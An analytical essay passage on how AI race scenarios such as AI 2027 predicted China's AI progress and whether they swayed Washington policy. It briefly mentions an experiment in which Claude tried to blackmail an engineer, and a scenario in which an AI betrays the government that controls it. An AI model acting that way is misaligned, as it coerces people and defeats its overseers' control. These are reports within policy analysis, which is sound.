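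A prediction that China will pursue superintelligence later is uninformative about Beijing if no amount of Chinese indifference counts against it. AI 2027 avoids this problem by having its General Secretary change his mind in mid-2026. Aschenbrenner is vaguer about the timing. Anthropic cannot account for current indifference by predicting a later change, because its paper describes China's desire to lead as a present fact.

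The cause of an awakening also matters for policy. If seeing a sufficiently powerful model would prompt Chinese leaders to start racing, softer language from Washington would not prevent it, although slower American development might delay it. American words and sanctions would matter much more if Chinese leaders would start racing because they believed the United States was trying to defeat them.

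In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved very good at finding security flaws, which showed that an American company had a tool that could help attack or defend computer systems throughout the world. If China's leaders tended to see AI as a technology like electricity, they would have had reason to reconsider. There is little public evidence that they did. The Five-Year Plan appeared in March, too early for its drafters to have taken account of the model, and Johnson was writing the previous autumn.

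Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still do not think that China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. But the newest work they cite for this judgement dates from the beginning of April 2026 and could hardly have recorded a Chinese response to Mythos. They also point to an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, so any change in Chinese thinking may have begun before Mythos appeared.

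Transformer mentions a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI. China's leaders might want such talks because American capabilities have newly frightened them, because they have always preferred cooperation, or because they hope to gain time to catch up. Xi's 2025 study session took place about three months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, so the Politburo can respond to events in AI fairly quickly. A similar meeting that named superintelligence as a danger or a goal would be the first public sign of a shift after Mythos, and a halt to the release of Chinese model weights would be stronger evidence.

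## How the predictions about China have turned out

In AI 2027, Beijing starts to take AGI seriously in mid-2026, so by December 2026 anyone could check the scenario's first claims about China. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited readers to do so, hoping that concrete predictions would let people judge "years later who was right". Aschenbrenner gave fewer dates. The firmest was in his warning about leaks to Beijing, which Axios quotes in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

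So far the forecasts have done well on quantities that follow a trend and badly on what the Chinese government would decide.

| Claim | Due date | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading American company is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals (AI 2027) | Late 2025 | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart | Wrong |
| Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones (AI 2027) | Mid-2026 | Most estimates fall between four and nine months | Right |
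| China has AI compute equal to three million H100 chips (AI 2027) | Mid-2026 | Official figures imply about 2.6 million in September | Partly right |
| Beijing starts to nationalise AI research and makes companies pool their work (AI 2027) | Mid-2026 | Dozens of laboratories still compete, some with state investors | Wrong, on public evidence |
| More than 80% of China's new AI chips go to one site (AI 2027) | Mid-2026 | China had 52 centres with over 10,000 AI chips each | Wrong |
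| The Pentagon contracts directly with the leading laboratory on a growing scale (AI 2027) | Late 2026 | The Pentagon had signed contracts with four companies in 2025 | Partly right |
| American laboratories leak key AGI breakthroughs to the party (*Situational Awareness*) | June 2025 to June 2026 | Americans accused Chinese companies of distillation, which is different | Public evidence cannot settle it |
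| China steals the weights of the best American model (AI 2027) | February 2027 | | Not yet due |
| China seeks an arms control treaty and Washington turns it down (AI 2027) | August 2027 | The two governments agreed on a dialogue in September 2026 | Not yet due |
| The US government runs an AGI project (*Situational Awareness*) | 2027 or 2028 | | Not yet due |

### How far behind Chinese models are

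The forecast of a six-month lag has held up well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results in its Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Aschenbrenner was also right, though vaguer, when he wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, that the country "isn't at all out of the game yet". Neither forecast required much insight into China, because somebody who expected the usual gap to continue would have done about as well.

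Epoch AI's shorter estimate compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. This does not measure China's position, because Google and OpenAI also publish open models, and Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as an online service. But the strongest open models did come from China. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap, so any gap expressed in months is approximate.

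The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The institute looked at only these two Chinese models, and only at cyber tasks. NDTV presents the result as a comparison of AI in general, but a model can be good at finding security flaws and poor at other work. Neither estimate covers models that companies keep to themselves, or how widely Chinese factories and armed forces use AI.

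The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4-Pro on software, mathematics, science, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity, and put it eight months behind. DeepSeek had claimed that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI placed it closer to the older GPT-5, except in mathematics, where it nearly matched the best models. CAISI also found that the gap was widening, but The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, notes that the gap stayed roughly constant on the independent Artificial Analysis index.

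Gaps expressed as percentages are even less reliable. When good models all score near the top of a test, a small difference in scores can represent many months of progress. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found the gap had "effectively closed", since Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent, because DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's model 83.4. But Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* adds that only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese. In late November the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47, which is 28 percent lower.

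Developers may also train their models to do well on familiar tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, whose versions of Chinese models may perform worse than the originals. If public benchmarks do understate the gap by almost half, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would be closer to eight.

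The gap also changed during 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July but fell to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might have grown to as much as nine months, from three to six. Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases as a result. Artificial Analysis had also changed its method, which accounts for part of the apparent decline.

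Chinese models six months behind the frontier can still do serious harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model for cyber tasks, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's researchers used the same model to build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users, at about $1,000 per attack. AI 2027 treats a gap of a few months as a measure of who would win a contest between states, but for the owner of an unprotected computer, the gap matters less than whether the attacker's model is good enough to break in.

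### A national network with dozens of competing laboratories

AI 2027 forecast China's chip shortage fairly well. Officials at a computing conference in Hunan put China's AI computing capacity at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports in *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An H100 performs about one petaflop, a thousandth of an exaflop, in the 16-bit arithmetic that such totals normally use, so this is roughly 2.6 million H100s. AI 2027 forecast three million for a few months earlier. The comparison is rough because the official total may include chips that are idle or poorly suited to training, and it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

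The forecast of where the chips would go was much less accurate. AI 2027 put 40 percent of China's AI compute at the Tianwan nuclear plant site by February 2027. But in September 2026, 52 Chinese centres each had more than 10,000 AI chips. Even Inner Mongolia, a main hub more than twice the size of France, had about a seventh of the national total in May, according to *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

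The state is trying to connect these centres. According to official figures in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), a government platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities at the end of 2025 but could assign work to only 110,000 of the country's 1.59 million petaflops, or about 7 percent. In October 2026 the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines for an integrated national network. A week later, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, Xi Jinping visited a computing hub and warned against disorderly expansion. These concerns fit a government managing an overbuilt industry better than one hurrying to reach superintelligence, whose leader would be more likely to complain that construction was too slow.

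Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* describes a draft plan under which state companies such as China Mobile would run most of the new datacentres, buy at least 80 percent of their technology from Chinese suppliers and link the country's scattered sites by 2028. The $295 billion would be spent over five years, while American technology companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese datacentres cost less to build, and the total excludes companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, but it does not look as if China would outbuild America, as Aschenbrenner thought possible.

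A network linking China's data centres could eventually allow the centralisation that AI 2027 describes without moving any chips. Liu Yunjie, a leading Chinese network scientist, wrote in the party journal *Qiushi* that tests of AI training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart had reached 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site. The figure needs independent confirmation, because Liu is arguing for the network and a test is easier than training a frontier model. If that efficiency holds at scale, Beijing could assign half the country's chips to one laboratory by changing how computing jobs are scheduled. At present, the network's stated purpose is to give businesses, scientists and public services easier access to computing power.

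China's AI companies have not merged either. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 Chinese language models and expects the resulting price war to keep the industry unprofitable until 2030. DeepSeek has state-backed investors but is preparing to list on the Shanghai stock exchange, with trading expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Forkast. In AI 2027, DeepSeek's fictional counterpart has absorbed its rivals' best researchers by then.

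AI 2027 expected centralisation to help Chinese laboratories learn from each other's methods. This has happened to some extent because the laboratories release their model weights, although the releases also help American laboratories. They may become less open. At the World AI Conference in 2026, the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes press reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. The laboratories could also already be sharing research secretly, but any such arrangement would have to leave the companies free to undercut each other's prices and seek their own investors, unlike the one in AI 2027.

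### Distillation and the theft of weights

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, saying they had used about 24,000 accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency made a similar accusation against Chinese developers in general, calling their distillation "aggressive, malicious and targeted", according to The Korea Times.

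These claims warrant caution, partly because Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and outsiders cannot inspect its account records. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The number of exchanges does not show how much a Chinese model gained from them, since a developer might question a rival's model to compare it with its own. Some observers took the quality of Kimi K3 in July as evidence that Chinese companies were no longer simply copying. The agencies' statement gives the accusation some support but does not establish how much of China's progress comes from copying.

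Events since October may provide better evidence of how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against it, and American companies increasingly hide the intermediate reasoning that makes a model's answers most useful for training another. Tom's Hardware cites a report that this is causing problems for DeepSeek. If Chinese progress now slows sharply, distillation was probably important, but Washington restricted chip rentals at around the same time, which could also cause a slowdown.

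AI 2027 predicts the theft of a model's weights, and distillation would not fulfil that prediction even if every accusation is true. A company that distils a rival's model still has to build and train its own, whereas a thief who copies the weights can run the original at once, remove its safeguards or train it further. The owner can also limit distillation by closing suspicious accounts, but cannot take back stolen weights.

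Distillation also depends on access to the model. In AI 2027, OpenBrain does not release Agent-2, so Chinese companies cannot query it and the Chinese government needs spies to obtain it. Chinese companies that rely on distilling public products tend to stay some distance behind, because they cannot distill a model that an American company has not released.

AI 2027 predicts that the Chinese state will steal the weights of a leading American model in February 2027. Aschenbrenner's prediction, that American research breakthroughs would leak to China by June 2026 at the latest, is much harder to check. A spy can memorise a training method and leave no trace, and a Chinese laboratory that uses the same method may have discovered it independently. Only the two governments' intelligence services could say with any confidence whether he was right, and they have good reasons to keep that information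 secret.

### Washington's laboratories and talks with Beijing

AI 2027 predicted that the Defense Department would start expanding its direct contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, for cyber work, data analysis and research. The Pentagon acted earlier and with more companies. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The armed forces did buy from the frontier laboratories, as the forecast predicted, but no single company stood out as their natural partner.

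That error affects the rest of the plot. AI 2027 put OpenBrain's American rivals three to nine months behind it in late 2025, but its authors now estimate that the gap between the top American companies was no more than two months. In the story, DeepCent is the only competitor close enough to make a pause dangerous. In 2026, an American company that paused for three months would have fallen behind other American companies but stayed ahead of most Chinese models. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the race is mainly between American companies, and strengthens Kokotajlo's later argument for regulating American companies first.

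Diplomacy has advanced sooner than in the scenario, where Chinese overtures in August 2027 are unsuccessful. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is far from an arms control treaty and could easily fail. But if the two governments are still talking in August 2027, the scenario will have been too pessimistic about Washington's willingness to engage.

### The authors' grades and what they cover

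Lifland and Kokotajlo published an assessment of their AI 2027 predictions in February 2026 and updated it in July. In the February version, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimate that the progress they could measure was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The best score on a well-known coding test was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, well short of the predicted 85 percent.

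The overall figure depends on how they combined the results. Seven of their 15 predictions concerned compute, so they averaged by category to avoid giving compute too much weight. A simple average of the individual results gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The result for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete also depends on which forecast it is compared with. Progress was slightly ahead of a typical run of their 2025 model but at only 66 percent of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error that, to their credit, they disclosed.

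The grades don't test the scenario's geopolitical predictions, because they cover 2025 and the scenario's first chapter on China is set in 2026. The assessment quotes the passage in which OpenBrain tries to win races against China and American competitors, but its comment covers only how much AI was helping with coding.

Accurate predictions about technical progress could still make the political predictions somewhat more credible. The political events in AI 2027 are reactions to powerful AI, so they become more likely if powerful AI arrives roughly when the scenario predicts. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario also predicted the American chip controls, although it put them in mid-2024, well over a year too late, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledges.

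AI 2027 deserves only limited credit for its predictions about China. The team could extend existing trends to forecast compute and revenue, but they had no such trend for a decision by the General Secretary to nationalise an industry, and the scorecard shows the difference. Lifland said in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when each is unlikely. That is a reasonable defence of getting details wrong, but a weaker one for centralisation, because AI 2027 calls it China's only advantage in August 2027.

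The team could also reply that the Chinese awakening is late because AI is late. The speed-up of AI research by AI, which alarms both governments in the story, has clearly lagged behind the forecast. This argument is somewhat persuasive, and it can be tested. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, events due in mid-2026 would happen around March 2027, and the theft of Agent-2 would move to about February 2028. If Chinese laboratories are still competing for customers and stock market investors well after March 2027, slow technical progress will no longer explain why Beijing has not acted as the scenario predicted.

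## Who read the scenarios and what officials did

A scenario can influence policy towards China without predicting China well, as long as officials read it and believe it. AI 2027 in particular had a very large audience. A much smaller number of officials have named a scenario in public, and decisions that would have been different without one are even harder to find.

### How far the scenarios travelled

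Within a few weeks of publishing AI 2027 in April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported almost a million visitors to its website and 166,000 views of their interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They had also appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show and on the podcast of Lawfare, which covers national security law. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists.

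Videos reached many more people than the text. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and makes films about the risks of AI, spent about $160,000, including staff time, on a film of AI 2027. The film had 8.9 million views by December 2025, and 80,000 Hours reported the following spring that it had passed ten million. The BBC World Service's own video about AI 2027 was also unusually popular.

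These figures overstate how many people know the whole story. The average viewer of the 80,000 Hours film watched 29 percent of it, or about ten minutes. 80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches or whether the film changes what they do. It also relays a remark from someone who had been interviewing "important people" and found that AI 2027 was the one thing that had got their attention. If that is true, the scenario reached an influential audience, but 80,000 Hours names neither the interviewer nor the people interviewed, so readers can't check whether any of them worked in government.

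AI Futures Project encouraged people to challenge its work. On its *About Us* page, it offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also thanks dozens of reviewers by name, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. Being listed does not imply agreement, since the list also includes Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about the technology behind today's AI.

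Some people wrote rival scenarios. In Yitzi's *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that each such shock might have a 30 percent chance of happening, which is too low for a story of the most likely events, although at least one would probably happen. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 66 percent. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes a scenario called "Plateau", in which AI reaches technical limits and cheaper models that run on local machines take over by 2027, so a race to AGI would make little sense.

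Public criticism of AI 2027 weakened the race narrative less than one might expect. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought AI 2027 underestimated the chance that China would match or overtake the United States, and the team behind the scenario said that many people shared this doubt. Another critic, Max Harms, argued that China would not clearly be falling behind, and so would not need to wake up and catch up. Both critics saw China as a stronger competitor than it is in the story, but neither addressed whether its leaders want superintelligence. Some of the film's viewers did object to the whole idea of America against China, a common complaint in the comments.

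Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, shared *Situational Awareness* on social media in 2024. She held no office at the time, and her post does not show that her father or his advisers read the essay.

### How Chinese readers received them

AI 2027 reached few readers in China. Researchers studied nine Chinese-language items about it, most from the first few days after its publication. A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had about 155,000 views, but a summary on the video site Bilibili had 105 and one blog post had 24.

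Four of the nine items left out almost all of China's part in the story. An article on the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper reprinted the timeline with every Chinese event removed. A Chinese-subtitled excerpt from the Patel interview ended before the discussion of the race with China. The blogger whose post had 24 views was able to describe the theft of the model and the threat to Taiwan by calling AI 2027 science fiction.

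The omissions probably reflect caution by writers and editors, since the story includes a coup against the Communist Party. But the AI 2027 website remained accessible in China without special software. The researchers suggest watching for whether the authorities begin to block foreign scenarios about AGI consistently, or to require a uniform line on them, because either could mean that the leadership had come to see AGI as a matter of national security. Such a change would be a useful sign, but the lack of blocking in 2025 is only weak evidence that the leadership did not yet see AGI that way. Chinese censors concentrate on material that might mobilise large numbers of people, and hardly anyone there was reading the scenario.

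Many Zhihu users complained that AI 2027 was biased against China, and some suspected it was meant to influence American policy. A few said Beijing should take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States. Their reaction is a small example of the hostility that could turn talk of a race into a real one, but internet users do not decide Chinese policy.

Anthropic's 2028 paper drew a more official response. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, published in a state newspaper on 10 June 2026, accused the company of using political power against its commercial rivals. The article says Anthropic wants to make Chinese developers look dependent on American technology, weaken them through sanctions, and win sales abroad. As evidence of the company's anxiety, it cites an analysis in which Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much to use as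 OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. It also mentions that Anthropic had been advertising for geopolitical analysts at salaries of up to $295,000.

The article treats the paper as a trade dispute. It summarises both of Anthropic's scenarios without mentioning superintelligence, and it advises Anthropic to lower its prices. This fits the view that Beijing thinks of AI mainly as an industry. But Science and Technology Daily published the piece in English, for foreign readers, and a government worried about falling behind would be unlikely to say so there.

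### The traces in Washington

Several events in Washington could be evidence that a scenario influenced officials. The table applies the three-part test to each of them.

| Event | Did officials know a scenario? | Did their beliefs change? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commission calls for an AGI programme, November 2024 | Plausible, but unproven | Unknown | Older talk of an AGI Manhattan Project, fear of a Chinese surprise |
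| Vice President Vance discusses a pause, May 2025 | Yes, he said he had read AI 2027 | No clear sign of it | Existing worries about an arms race |
| Members of Congress warn about AGI and China, 2025 and 2026 | Some congressional staff did | Unknown | DeepSeek, Claude Mythos Preview, company witnesses |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Vance did | Its direction was set before AI 2027 | Company requests, the older race narrative |
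| Washington and Beijing agree on an AI dialogue, September 2026 | Unknown | Washington became readier to talk | Earlier Chinese requests, more powerful models |

### Vance and the question of a pause

Vance's interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat appeared in May 2025, about seven weeks after AI 2027. Douthat had already interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast. Vance had not listened to that episode, but he told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". He may have read all of it or only a summary, but few claims that a scenario influenced an official have such good evidence that the official encountered it.

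Douthat then asked whether the American government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In AI 2027, the officials who vote to keep racing make much the same argument.

People in Washington had been making Vance's argument for years, and Douthat's question already referred to an arms race and to reasons that Vance had given, so Vance's remarks don show that he took the argument from AI 2027. He also described a different fear from the one in the scenario. He imagined China controlling a powerful AI and using it to dominate Americans. In both endings of AI 2027, the Chinese government fails to control its AI, which betrays it. A reader who had accepted that part of the story would worry about China losing control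 of its AI as well as about China winning.

Some critics see the interview as proof that AI 2027 backfired. They say people have taken it as a warning about China rather than about unsafe AI because of how it is written. In their view, the arms race drives the plot, the spying and military threats are more exciting than the alignment research, and only an American system turns out to be safe. This makes winning the race and making AI safe look like the same goal. The critics also say that if AI 2027 was meant to persuade the White House to consider a pause, it failed completely.

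Defenders reply that for a decade before AI 2027 appeared, Washington had judged every new technology by whether it would help beat China. They therefore think it remarkable that a vice president did not immediately dismiss a pause, and they take his uncertainty as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control.

The critics are right that a reader can accept the story's premise, that China is two months behind, and reject its conclusion, that the United States should slow down anyway. But the critics and the defenders both rely on a few sentences from one interview. To show that AI 2027 made Vance more hawkish or more cautious, either side would need to know how he would have answered the same question in March 2025, before the scenario was published. Reactions elsewhere do not settle it either. Some viewers of the film objected to the emphasis on China, while several Chinese writers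 removed China and still had a story about uncontrolled AI.

Catholic News Agency (2025) reported that in the same interview Vance also looked forward to moral guidance on AI from Pope Leo XIV. A year later the pope issued an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, that urged restraint in developing AI without stopping progress. Vance said the parts he had read sounded very profound, according to Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo's AI Warnings Profound* (2026), which relays an NBC News report. If Vance ever supports slowing AI down, the pope will be at least as likely a cause as Kokotajlo.

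### The commission that wanted a Manhattan Project

The closest match between a scenario and an official proposal came earlier. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner called for a government-led project to build AGI before China did. On 19 November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. A forum discussion, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), notes that the commission also wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts, which suggests it had thought about how to pay for a long programme.

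Congress created the commission in 2000 to study relations with China. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* describes it as well respected in Washington and says every AI policy researcher's phone lit up at once over the recommendation. But the commission can only advise, so its recommendation is evidence of what its members wanted, not of government policy.

The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the commission's evidence that China was racing towards AGI and found none. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he writes that the 793-page annual report, which has 344 endnotes, mentions AGI only a handful of times, all in the sections that recommend building it. But Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", and Reuters printed the claim without challenging it. Lovely accepts that China may be racing,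 but asks why the commissioners would leave out good evidence if they had it.

He also found technical mistakes. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI a model. Its definition of AGI is a more serious problem, because the same sentence includes systems that are only as good as humans and requires them to surpass the best human minds at every task. With that definition, Congress could spend a great deal on this programme without being able to tell when it had succeeded.

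Lovely compares the report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. The comparison is a good reason to demand evidence before starting an expensive programme, but it can't show that the commissioners were wrong about China.

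Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, later explained in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) why he had not waited for such evidence. He said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. DeepSeek's success two months after the report surprised many Americans, which seemed to support his view.

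This argument has some merit, because intelligence agencies do miss things. But it would justify a crash programme in any technology where China might be ahead, and it leaves out the possibility that an American programme would cause China to start the one it was meant to beat. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Obsolete reprints, asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two after reaching AGI. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible and would hurry to build their own. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government.

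*Situational Awareness* may have given the commission the idea. The essay had been circulating for five months, and Kuiken wanted the government to work through contracts with AI companies, much as Aschenbrenner did. But Altman was already telling officials about a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017, so the phrase doesn't prove that the commissioners had read Aschenbrenner. Kuiken and the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, do not mention any scenario in the Axios interview. An early draft that cited the essay, or an email from a commissioner recommending it, would make the case much stronger.

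### What members of Congress cite

In June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, called AI the central technology in a "new Cold War", AP reported in *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI", according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. That claim goes further than the Chinese documents. Ritchie Torres, another Democrat, thought the first country to build superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century.

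Torres's remark sums up the race narrative in one sentence. He could have found it in *Situational Awareness* or AI 2027, but also in better-known works. Perry World House notes that Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and others, argues that states will rush to be first with AGI because it will be decisive in politics.

Members' references at the hearing suggest other influences. According to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a detailed commentary on the hearing, Krishnamoorthi showed a film clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and cited a remark by OpenAI's chief scientist about building a bunker before releasing AGI. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Jack Clark, a witness from Anthropic, told the committee that a "country of geniuses" in a datacentre might be possible by late 2026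 or early 2027. Members could therefore have learned from Clark to expect very powerful AI by about 2027, whether or not they had heard of AI 2027.

Most of the hearing was about beating China, but loss of control also came up several times. Krishnamoorthi announced a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that could do their own research, and Seth Moulton wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, described two races, an ordinary one with China and one that humanity as a whole could lose to superintelligence. The hearing is evidence that talk of China doesn't always displace talk of safety, but not that a scenario put either subject on the agenda.

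Congressional staff had some contact with AI 2027. AI Futures Project lists them among past participants in its tabletop exercise. Staff draft questions and brief members, so they could pass on the scenario's ideas without anyone citing it in public. Tracing any influence would require knowing which offices the participants worked for and comparing what those members said before and after the exercise.

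Congress was still hearing about the race the following January, when Matt Pottinger of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His testimony was titled *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). Congress also heard the opposite view on 16 April, when Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Select Committee that Chinese policymakers were pursuing a broad effort, from chips to applications, rather than making AGI their goal (Chan 2026).

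The hearing at which Chan spoke was about China's "campaign to steal America's AI edge". Members questioned witnesses about distillation and how China obtained advanced AI despite export controls, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). These are two of the main subjects of Anthropic's 2028 paper, but the hearing took place four weeks before the paper appeared. Anthropic may still have influenced Congress through its public accusation in February that three Chinese companies had engaged in distillation, rather than through the scenario.

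Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also seems to have frightened legislators more directly than any story about a future model. On the same day as the Select Committee's hearing, members of a House Oversight subcommittee met AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account on the website of Rep. Dave Min's office, says that many of the members worried openly about the model's ability to break into banks and government agencies. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the AI race might lead people to engineer "our own destruction". AI 2027 raises a similar concern, but the new model was a more immediate reason for his question.

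### What the companies were already saying

Technology companies had learned long before the scenarios appeared that invoking China helped them persuade officials in Washington. There is a strong case that these companies influenced policy, so any claim about the scenarios' influence has to be weighed against it.

Technology companies and investors used the race narrative to resist regulation. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, according to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the AI race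 with China, and its chief executive argued that separate state laws would help China surge ahead.

Companies also used the prospect of an AI race with China to sell to the armed forces. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States, and that the country that brought new technology into war-fighting fastest would win. Scale AI received a defence contract worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

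When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to all its proposals. These included faster datacentre construction, more use of AI in government and looser copyright rules for training data. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI.

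Several officials also came from the technology industry or the firms that invest in it, and could easily have heard about a race with China before they read AI 2027. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, had invested in Palantir, Meta and xAI. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI. Helberg, the commissioner who said China was racing to AGI, advised the chief executive of Palantir and later took a senior post at the State Department. Vance had worked for one of Peter Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

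Given this history, officials who cite a scenario quite likely agreed with it already. Similarly, Perry World House says the fears in AI 2027 were already widespread in the defence world. A defence official may therefore find the scenario convincing because it matches what he has already heard. Perry World House adds that military contractors benefit from the prospect of a Chinese victory, whether or not they believe it will happen.

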